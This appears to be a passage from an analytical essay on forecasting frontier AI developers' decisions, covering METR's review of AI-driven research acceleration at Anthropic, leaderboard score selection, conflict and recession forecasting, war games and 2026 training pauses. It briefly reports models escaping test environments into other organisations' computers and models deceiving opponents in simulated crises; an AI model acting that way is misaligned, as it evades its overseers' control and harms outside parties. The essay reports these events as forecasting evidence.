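Outsiders can sometimes infer more from a published number than the company spells out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the figure much as Flyorov had used the journals. He argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

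Such an inference depends on how much code contributes to research output. If output is proportional to code^a × other work^(1−a), and only code has increased, eightfold, then output rises by a factor of 8^a, which is 2.8 if a is one half, 2 if a is one third and 1.5 if a is one fifth. Nobody outside the company knows a, and people inside may not know it either. The company's overall rate of progress also depends on computing power, so it is not the same as output per researcher.

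### Choosing which score to show

Developers can mislead forecasters with true numbers by choosing which ones to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes, and companies advertise their ranks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from the site, while 83 models that anyone can download received 29.7% between them. Training on these data raised a model's win rate on a related test by up to 112%. The site's operators disputed parts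 of the analysis and said that every developer could submit models for testing.

Picking the best score from several versions of a model overstates its ability, even if the versions are equally good. If luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will on average score about 20 points above their true level, and the best of three about 8. A developer that always tests 27 versions will look better than it is, but its rate of improvement will look about right. One that goes from three versions to 27 will seem to gain about 12 points even if its models haven't improved. The ranking is therefore less reliable for measuring one company's lead over another than for extrapolating the whole industry's trend.

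In April 2025, Meta also advertised second place on the site for a version of Llama 4 adapted for conversation, which was not the version it released for download. When the site tested the released version, it ranked 32nd. If this was deception, it lasted only about a week, because Meta had to release a model and anyone could test it. Outsiders can't check a developer's claims this way if it keeps its best models to itself.

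### What METR saw at Anthropic

A company can also let outsiders examine its internal models and documents. METR's access to developers had been growing for a year before its investigation at Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models. METR (2026) still criticized a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crude.

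From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, records of code and of spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

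For the main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025 and got the ratio of 1.9 mentioned earlier. At that ratio, an index that had been rising by 10 points a year would now be rising by 19. METR states its conclusion more loosely, as about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks.

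According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It gave little weight to polls on the company's internal Slack, in which employees said that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, because they had answered quickly and because a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

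The index may overstate acceleration because it measures tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But it may also miss acceleration that is only now beginning as AI takes over more of the research.

Leaving out the unreleased models would have changed the result, though not by much. Anthropic's estimate from a few weeks earlier, based on fewer models, was about 1.7, and the difference is small compared with METR's margin of error. But Mowshowitz notes that someone with only the public models could have argued for a single jump in the spring and no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

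The review also made it possible to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it told an outsider in confidence, which bears on Fearon's argument. Its August risk report had a public and a private version. METR read both and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The consultant Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under 2, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

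This was a small distortion, and the private version also said that the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a factor of 2 mattered to readers who wanted to know how close Anthropic was to its own warning levels. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

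### What access leaves hidden

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic could redact anything it hadn't already made public. Redaction was a much easier way to control what the public learned than faking evidence. To fake it, Anthropic would have had to keep falsified test scores, code records, computing bills and interviews consistent with one another for 11 weeks.

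| Hidden variable | What METR saw | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | test scores, training data | that they exist, roughly when training ended, and their effect on the estimate |
| Training compute | figures for many kinds of training | that faster growth in it didn't cause the acceleration |
| Speed of research | trends, surveys, interviews | about twice the earlier pace, possibly 1.3 or 3 times |
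| Limits on further progress | evidence that changed METR's mind several times | that METR saw no major limit for the next 12 months |
| What leaders would do if a rival pulled ahead | not among the data METR listed | nothing |

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and useful to rivals. This is a real downside of disclosure, like the 30 in the example above. But a company that merely wanted to keep its advantage would say the same thing, and the public cannot tell which motive mattered more.

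The timing also invites some suspicion. METR published two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut, which followed a share sale that raised $81 billion, according to WPXI. News that alarms safety researchers can attract investors. McCandlish said the work with METR had begun earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating, and METR takes no payment for such work. Anthropic may still have welcomed the publicity.

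Many outside experts guessed wrong without the internal data. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. He concludes that outsiders should have believed the people inside the companies, who had been saying loudly that progress was speeding up. In this case he was right, and the insiders' claims, though easy to make, were more accurate than the sceptics' models. But forecasters had good reason to discount those claims, since the companies were raising money and nobody outside could tell which claims were true until somebody had checked.

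Anthropic has since promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, separately from the METR review. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, which is the third of five principles for legislation discussed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will accept them too. An evaluator who stays all year could notice when a new training run starts, or check whether a company does what it announced, including whether Anthropic keeps to the delay it has promised.

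How much this helps forecasters depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish and how soon. A monthly figure for the computing power used in training would be more useful than a long report with its best evidence removed. Anthropic already publishes some figures of this kind. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in one week of July. But Anthropic chose the week and measured the share itself, and embedded evaluators could check both the choice and the measurement.

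Intentions would be harder to discover. Israel had a source close to Sadat, but the source's reports helped sustain Israeli belief in the Concept after Sadat had abandoned the policy it described. An evaluator at an AI company might likewise read every planning document and still not learn what the chief executive would do if a rival released a much better model, because the chief executive may not have decided.

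## Whether any method has caught turning points in other fields and in simulations

AI developers have made too few large decisions to show whether anyone can predict the next one. Researchers in other fields have tried for decades to forecast wars, recessions and the outcomes of negotiations, and some of their results can be compared with the persistence forecast.

Both sides accept that persistence does well while a pattern lasts, but they disagree about whether any method does better when the pattern breaks. A fair test needs forecasts recorded before the event, a simple baseline, and a count of false alarms as well as hits. Most of the evidence lacks at least one of these.

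### Wars that continue and wars that begin

Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflict. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes the first VIEWS competition, in which 15 teams forecast how much violence would rise or fall in conflicts involving governments.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model that always predicted no change beat most of the entries on common measures of accuracy. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss the start of fighting in previously peaceful places. PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, reports more favourably that models could learn to predict changes in deaths better than a baseline. Both accounts can be true if a few entries beat the baseline and most didn't.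 *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) found that a simple combination of the entries predicted better than the average entry, but the average entry was probably easier to beat than the no-change model.

Wars tend to recur and to cluster in space, so a model based only on where people have recently been fighting can predict them well. Most places are also at peace. In the VIEWS data, there are no deaths in 87% of monthly observations of countries and 99% of monthly observations of squares about 55 km across.

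The model in *The geometry of conflict* (2026) forecasts only for zones with deaths in the previous 12 months. Those zones account for most future deaths, because active wars mostly stay where they are, but the model can't warn of fighting anywhere else. The paper also explains why a model that minimises average error is unlikely to predict the start of a conflict. Suppose a quiet district has a 2% chance of fighting that would kill 100 people next month. A forecast of zero deaths has an average squared error of 0.02 × 100² = 200. The best single forecast is 2 deaths, with an error of 196, while a forecast of 100 deaths has an error of 9,800. Training therefore pushes the model towards a forecast of 2 deaths, which is too low to be taken as a warning.

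A probability distribution would be more useful, since a 2% chance of 100 deaths and a certainty of 2 deaths have the same average but call for different responses. So Hegre and colleagues asked the thirteen teams in their second competition to forecast the probability of every possible death toll. Two of the simpler models used only each country's recent history, and their designers acknowledged that these models could not predict new trends.

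In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh looked for warning signs of conflict other than past violence. They extracted topics from 3.8 million newspaper articles and trained a model to predict later conflict from them. They found that it could forecast the start of conflict in previously peaceful countries, which is evidence that some turning points can be anticipated.

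The low baseline risk still limits how useful such a warning is. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 peaceful countries will have a war within a year, and that a model flags 60% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 6 countries that will have a war and 99 that won't, so about 6% of its warnings are right, and a flagged country will most likely stay at peace. A diplomat with an easy way to calm tensions would still want these warnings, because a persistence forecast would miss all ten wars.

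Language models have a similar weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested whether they could predict escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace. They captured broad patterns, especially peaceful and stable ones, but struggled with finer trends and death counts.

### Recessions nobody was hiding

Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, found in a 2001 study that the consensus of private forecasters had predicted two of the 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s by a year in advance. A 2018 paper by Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Loungani covered 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, and found that the consensus had predicted five by April of the year before. A persistence forecast, which assumes that growth will continue, would have predicted none, so the economists caught about three more recessions in every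 hundred.

The comparison is a little unfair to the economists, because they were publishing a single figure for growth. If the data covered every country in every year, there was a recession in about one year in ten, so the odds against one were about 8.5 to 1. To think a recession more likely than not, a forecaster would need evidence at least 8.5 times as likely to appear before a recession as at other times. A forecaster who thought the chance of a recession had risen to 40% could still reasonably forecast growth. However, An and colleagues found that forecasters knew recession years would be different but underestimated how different until the year was nearly over.

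These failures also bear on the objection from strategic adaptation. Households and companies that cut their spending aren't trying to surprise economists, yet economists miss the resulting downturn. A missed turning point is therefore weak evidence that an actor adapted to a forecast or hid its plans.

A much simpler method has done better. Lenders normally charge more interest over ten years than over three months, but when investors expect a downturn they also expect lower interest rates, which can push the long-term rate below the short-term one. Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin showed in the 1990s that this gap helped to predict American recessions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has used a version of their model in which

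P(recession in 12 months) = Φ(−0.533 − 0.633 × gap).

Φ converts the number in brackets to a probability using the normal distribution. The gap is the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate, in percentage points. A gap of 2 gives a probability of about 4%, a gap of 0 gives 30%, and a gap of −1 gives 54%.

In 2009 Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams compared a model of this kind with a long-running survey of professional forecasters. The forecasters had essentially no ability to predict recessions a few quarters ahead, while the interest-rate gap contained useful information. The forecasters could see the gap for free, so they had apparently been giving it too little weight.

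Then the gap turned negative in late 2022 and stayed there for about two years. The formula's estimate reached about 70% in 2023, and no recession followed. In October 2022, Bloomberg's more elaborate model had put the chance of a recession within a year at 100%. That forecast's Brier score was 1, the worst possible. The interest-rate gap probably still beats persistence over the whole record, but that record contains fewer than ten recessions, and one more false alarm as large as the one in 2023 would noticeably weaken that advantage.

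### Tetlock's experts against extrapolation

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most of his questions had three possible answers: no change, an increase or a decrease. Overall the experts did little better than they would have by giving each answer the same probability, and Tetlock found no area in which they clearly beat crude extrapolation.

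The experts were also too confident. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen. An expert who says 0% about events that happen 15% of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.15. Saying 15% instead would improve the score to 0.13 without any new knowledge of the subject.

Extrapolation succeeded here without catching any breaks, since an extrapolated trend contains none. It won because experts who predicted breaks lost more accuracy on false alarms than they gained on hits. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had left out questions easy enough for any expert to get right, so the study understates what experts know. That is a fair defence of expertise in general, but it helps little with forecasting AI developers, because whether one will pause is a hard question.

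Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, and found that some volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, were consistently better than others. Their scores are averages over many questions, and a forecaster can get a good average by being suitably confident that nothing will change. These results therefore aren't direct evidence of skill at predicting turning points either.

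### Turning positions and power into a forecast

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used a model of bargaining to forecast policy decisions and negotiations since the early 1980s. Experts supply three numbers for each actor with a stake in the decision: position (the outcome the actor wants), power (the influence it could exert), and salience (the share of that influence it would use on this issue).

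The model first treats the decision as a weighted vote. Between any two outcomes, each actor supports the one nearer its position, with a weight equal to its power times its salience times the difference between its distances to the two outcomes. When distance is measured this simply, the outcome that beats all others is the weighted median, the position with no more than half of the total power times salience on either side.

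Suppose a government is deciding how long developers must wait before using a new model in their own research, and an accident then makes the president and legislators care more about the issue.

| Actor | Preferred wait | Power | Salience before and after | Power × salience before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0 days | 70 | 90%, 90% | 63, 63 |
| President | 30 days | 100 | 20%, 60% | 20, 60 |
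| Legislators | 90 days | 80 | 40%, 90% | 32, 72 |

Before the accident, the developers have 63 of the 115 points, so the model forecasts no wait. Afterwards they have 63 of 195, and the median moves to the president's position of 30 days. The forecast changes even though everyone's power and preferences stay the same. A model like this can therefore predict a break that doesn't show in past decisions, provided that somebody updates the salience in time.

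The model then simulates bargaining. Each actor decides whether to press each of the others to change position, and its chance of winning depends on who would support it. If the legislators press the president to accept 90 days, the developers will side with the president, so the legislators' chance is 72/195, or 37%. An actor makes a demand if it expects to gain more by doing so than by leaving things alone. A target that doesn't care much may give in without a fight, and one that faces several credible demands accepts whichever requires the smallest change. The model updates the positions and repeats the process until no actor expects to gain enough from another round.

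Bueno de Mesquita's supporters claim his model is right about 90% of the time. Stanley Feder, who worked at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reported this figure for a version the agency used in the 1980s, and found that it predicted the exact outcome about twice as often as conventional analysis. But the CIA's conventional forecasts were usually right too, so the 90% is weak evidence of skill without a baseline. If 85% of the disputes had ended with no change in policy, always predicting no change would have been right 85% of the time.

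One published forecast did anticipate a turning point. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita predicted that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini. Another cleric, Hussein-Ali Montazeri, then became the official heir, but when Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei succeeded him and Rafsanjani became president. Bueno de Mesquita says he was wrong about President Clinton's health care reform, partly because a corruption case removed a congressman whose influence the forecast had relied on.

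His critics mainly object that he made most of his forecasts privately for companies and governments. The clients chose the questions, and outsiders can't count the misses. Stephen Walt of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 2009 that nobody knew whether the forecasts were right nine times in ten or nine times in a thousand.

*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and colleagues, provides a more independent check. It used expert interviews about 162 disputed points in European laws to compare several models' predictions with the results. A version of the bargaining model was less accurate than an average of the positions weighted by power and salience. This suggests that the experts' numbers contribute more to the forecast than the simulated bargaining does. The weighted average can also make a turning point look smaller. In the example above, it would go from 30 days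 to 42, while the median jumps from 0 to 30.

### Getting people to act out the conflict

In a 2002 study, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared ways of predicting decisions in six real conflicts, including artists' occupation of a Dutch museum, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel over water between states in the Middle East. Participants read a description of the situation and the people involved, then chose from a list of possible decisions. One method was role-playing, in which each participant took the part of someone in the conflict and the group's decision counted as its forecast.

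| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

When Green extended the comparison to eight conflicts in 2005, role-play stayed at 62% accuracy, while the game theorists fell to about 32%, against about 28% for choosing at random. Green and J. Scott Armstrong later asked people to think hard about each party's point of view without acting it out, and these participants were right about a third of the time or slightly less. The benefit of role-play therefore seems to come from the interaction, because players can respond to each other instead of having to imagine alone how one side will respond to the other's response.

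George Wright, Paul Goodwin and others published comments on the 2002 study, some of which questioned whether it was a fair test of game theory. The game theorists worked from short descriptions, had no data on what the parties valued, and didn't have to build a formal model. Their results are therefore better evidence about game theorists' judgement than about the kind of incentive model described earlier.

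Six or eight conflicts is also a very small sample. The 158 role-play forecasts aren't 158 independent tests, because many groups played the same conflict. If a method's accuracy typically varied by 30 percentage points from one conflict to another, its average over six conflicts would have a standard error of 30/√6, or about 12 points. Role-play would still do better than chance, but exactly how much better is uncertain.

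A more serious problem for using the method on AI is that a researcher wrote the descriptions and the lists of options after the conflicts were over. Even a careful researcher will find it easier to leave out irrelevant facts and include the right option when they know the outcome. Green also compared role-play with chance and with other forecasters, so the results don't show how often the parties did what a persistence forecast would have predicted.

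### What happens in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build very advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included experts or people training to join the field.

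The players form teams, usually representing two states and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policy actions, of any kind it can describe, and divides its research effort among the available AI projects. It can keep either choice secret. The teams commit to their choices without seeing each other's, and a facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for budget and for military, cyber and diplomatic power. The game builds towards "radically transformative AI", a technology with effects on the scale of farming or the steam engine. A final dice roll determines whether the technology is safe.

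In the games, companies almost always raced when research was public. Teams spied on each other, stole research and secretly broke commitments. Governments usually reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one usually defected. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader.

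The result most relevant to forecasting is that no team delayed deploying the final technology because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it a chance to delay, and many players knew about these concerns and had discussed them during the game. Some games included a pause before the final deployment stage, and those games often went better.

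The 43 games are samples of how people behave in this game. If they were independent samples of how real companies behave, a count of zero would put the chance of such a delay below about 7%, with 95% confidence. But the designers wrote the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and companies did race ahead in most games. The facilitator also privately asks each party to an agreement whether it wants to cheat. The game ends soon after deployment, so players don't face the consequences of a reckless choice, and a cautious team may never find out what it gained.

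The observers weren't independent either. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions, compared notes and co-wrote the paper. They completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all this and add that players from Europe and North America were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders. The same assumptions about China or about companies can therefore produce the same result in dozens of games.

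The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, so that players would take the possibility seriously, and the faster pace turned out to be closer to reality. Their choice of actors has held up less well, because the game concentrates on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treats start-ups as outside shocks, whereas start-ups went on to produce many of the leading models. Neither result tests whether the players' decisions resemble real ones. OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra is a reminder that real companies face pressures the players don't, but it doesn't refute the pattern, because that model was well short of the game's final technology.

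### Language models in the role of leaders

Researchers have begun to test whether language models make the same choices as the people they imitate. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities in four scenarios: a crisis in the Middle East, US-China tension over Taiwan, a dispute over the Arctic, and a wildfire. Each group played a government or organisation and made economic, security and political choices, with three to six options for each. Every scenario except the wildfire had two rounds.

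In the first round, which had 63 decisions, the models chose the same option as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, which had 45, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Random picks from three to six options would agree 17% to 33% of the time, so the models did about as well as chance in the second round. Agreement was highest for the wildfire and lowest for the Arctic, which is discouraging for forecasting rivalry between states.

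The drop in the second round may be due to missing information rather than to how well the models understand people. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, but the prompt printed in the paper covers both rounds in a single answer, so the models apparently made their later choices without that information. The study also seems to have had only one group of students for each role, so it can't show how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If two groups would agree only 55% of the time, the best models' first-round results are about as good as one could hope for.

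Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts with those of teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and simulated teams showed considerable overall agreement, but their individual actions differed significantly, and the models could be more aggressive. These differences matter for forecasting what a government will do next, because that requires predicting individual actions.

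The models' choices also depend on settings unrelated to the crisis. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), a small model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, ten times for each set-up. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the average escalation score by 48%. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to consider ways of calming the situation lowered it by 57%. The countries, their aims and the starting point were the same throughout. This is good news for officials who want cautious advice, as Elbaum and Panter say, but a forecaster needs to know which setting corresponds to the real government, and the simulation provides no way to find out.

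Changing the model can matter even more. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found that in 90 simulated crises, one model ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per game and another ordered 0.90. A forecaster's estimate of a leader's ruthlessness isn't yet reliable if it can nearly quadruple with a different model.

Solopova and colleagues found that all six models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation and rarely reasoned as adversaries. In Kenneth Payne's 2026 simulation of nuclear crises, which their paper describes, frontier models deceived their opponents and reasoned about what those opponents believed. The models can therefore act as deceptive leaders in some set-ups, but neither study tested whether they could predict when a real leader would change course.

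### How much better than persistence

The interest-rate gap has the best public evidence of beating persistence at turning points, despite its long false alarm. Both it and the newspaper model are promising because they use information from outside the pattern they are meant to predict. Role-play has the largest measured advantage, about 35 percentage points over chance, but nobody has shown how much of that would remain in a comparison with persistence. The bargaining model has one impressive public forecast and a success rate that outsiders can't check. Intelligence Rising and the language models have no record of predicting real turning points.

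In the earlier example of monthly forecasts of a pause, even a model that flagged the right month scored only slightly better than persistence. Distinguishing that advantage from luck would require many breaks, and frontier developers have had very few so far.

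## Whether forecasters anticipated the developers' slowdown of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for safety reasons for the first time. Anthropic then delayed a large training run. Forecasting sites had hosted questions about pauses like these since 2023, so these are among the few decisions by frontier developers for which people had published probabilities in advance.

### The odds beforehand

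In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked users of Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. None did. A second Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all*, asked whether any of the three would announce before 2026 a pause in all training runs above a certain size. In December 2024 the 81 people who had answered gave this a 4% chance, and by October 2025 the forecast had fallen to 0.1%.

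The forecast fell partly because less time remained. If the risk had been the same every month, a 4% chance over the whole period would have shrunk to about 0.9% by October. The forecasters went well below that, so they had also become more confident that nothing would happen. They were right about 2025, but OpenAI announced a pause ten months later.

Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, listed a contract that would pay $1 if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI paused for safety reasons before 2027. The contract's price is roughly the probability that traders give the event. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* listed it at 10% in early June 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13% a few days later.

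However, ClearMarket put the market's total volume at only about $5,000, with $4 in the latest day, so someone who had worked out that a pause was likely could have won very little by betting on it. Kalshi also barred the four companies' employees and anyone with inside information, which was fair to the other traders but excluded the people who knew most.

OpenAI's own rules offered better evidence. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, so that it could work out further safeguards. A forecaster could therefore have multiplied the chance that an OpenAI model would reach that level in 2026 by the chance that OpenAI would then honor that commitment. If these chances were 30% and 60%, this route alone gave an 18% chance of a pause,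 which is more than Kalshi's traders gave all four companies combined.

These percentages are invented, and the second would have been hard to estimate. OpenAI had said that it might relax its requirements if a competitor was less careful, and Anthropic had just dropped a similar promise.

### From a dropped promise to a delayed model

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

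Tech Trenches, a technology blog that is scathing about Anthropic, reports a later post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic had also given up its promise of restraint in February, and anyone who took that as a sign of what it would do next would have expected it to hurry.

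In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, were still on hold, but smaller runs and product work continued. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused more training. The company also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

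Between those two pauses, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons were that AI was starting to help build its own successors and that more capable agents could cause far more damage if they misbehaved as OpenAI's had. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal.

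On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz concluded from it, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own. He thought it would let the evaluators in, but that the other measures had to be adopted across the industry.

This forecast lasted five weeks, until Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) summarises it. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Whatever its rivals did, it would also try out the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, to limit how fast AI can improve itself,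 and to create a power to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

Google showed no public sign of slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### How the forecasts score

Whether the forecasters were right depends partly on what counts as a pause. Kalshi's full contract, *AIPAUSE*, covers a pause in the development or training of any model, or in any other AI research, as long as the reason is safety. The second Metaculus question was narrower about which runs had to stop, but a pause of any length counted, according to Manifold's copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. Manifold also has its own question about 2026, with the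 loosest terms of all.

| Question | What counts | OpenAI's August pause | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, before 2025 | pausing a model after detecting dangerous capabilities | probably | no |
| Metaculus, before 2026 | announcing a pause in all training runs above some size | arguable | arguable |
| Kalshi, before 2027 | pausing any training, development or AI research for safety | yes | probably |
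| Manifold, before 2027 | a concrete step mainly for safety, such as halting training or delaying a product | yes | yes |

The table includes the two expired deadlines only to compare the terms. The second row is arguable because OpenAI held back its largest runs of one kind of training, and Anthropic postponed a single run that hadn't started. Kalshi's higher price doesn't prove that people had become more worried since 2025, because its contract was also easier to satisfy.

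The table gives a reading of the terms, not Kalshi's ruling, because Kalshi can review an outcome before it pays. On that reading the event happened, so a forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, one of 13% scores 0.76, and the persistence forecast of 0% scores 1. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all three, but in 2025 it would have done much worse than Metaculus, whose 4% forecast scored 0.002.

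One event can't settle which forecaster had the better model. Suppose one model gave a pause in 2026 a 10% chance and another gave it 40%. The pause was four times as likely under the second model, so a person who had trusted the two equally should now be 80% confident in the second. But suppose each model had also given its same probability for 2024 and for 2025, when no pause happened. The chance of two years without a pause was 0.9², or 81%, under the first model and 0.6², or 36%, under the second. Those two years favour the first model by 2.25 to 1, so the evidence from all three years favours the second by less than 2 to 1.

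The August pause, OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay are closer to one piece of evidence for the 40% model than to three. They had some of the same causes, and the people who made the later two decisions knew about the August pause.

The evidence is much stronger against forecasters who had come to think a pause was practically impossible. The August pause favours a forecast of 10% over one of 0.1% by 100 to 1, and two years without a pause offset very little of that. So the evidence from 2026 counts against an extreme persistence forecast but does little to show which of the more moderate models is best.

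Forecasters did adjust quickly after the first pause. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the odds on Polymarket, another betting exchange. Spread evenly over the days left in each contract, Kalshi's 10% in June works out to about a one in 2,000 chance per day that any of four companies would pause, and Polymarket's 40% to about one in 40 per day for Anthropic alone. The contracts aren't identical, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

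Even the October forecast is hard to score. Anthropic's prospectus came out before the end of the month, but the delay it disclosed was to a training run that wasn't due to start until November. If this counts as pausing training in October, the 40% forecast scores 0.36; otherwise it scores 0.16.

The slowdown barely affected forecasts of spending. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, and the company can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, according to the Wall Street Journal report he quotes.

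### What OpenAI was responding to

New information, legal or political pressure, commercial interest, and the knowledge that others were watching could each have led the developers to slow down. Only the last of these could support the objection from strategic adaptation.

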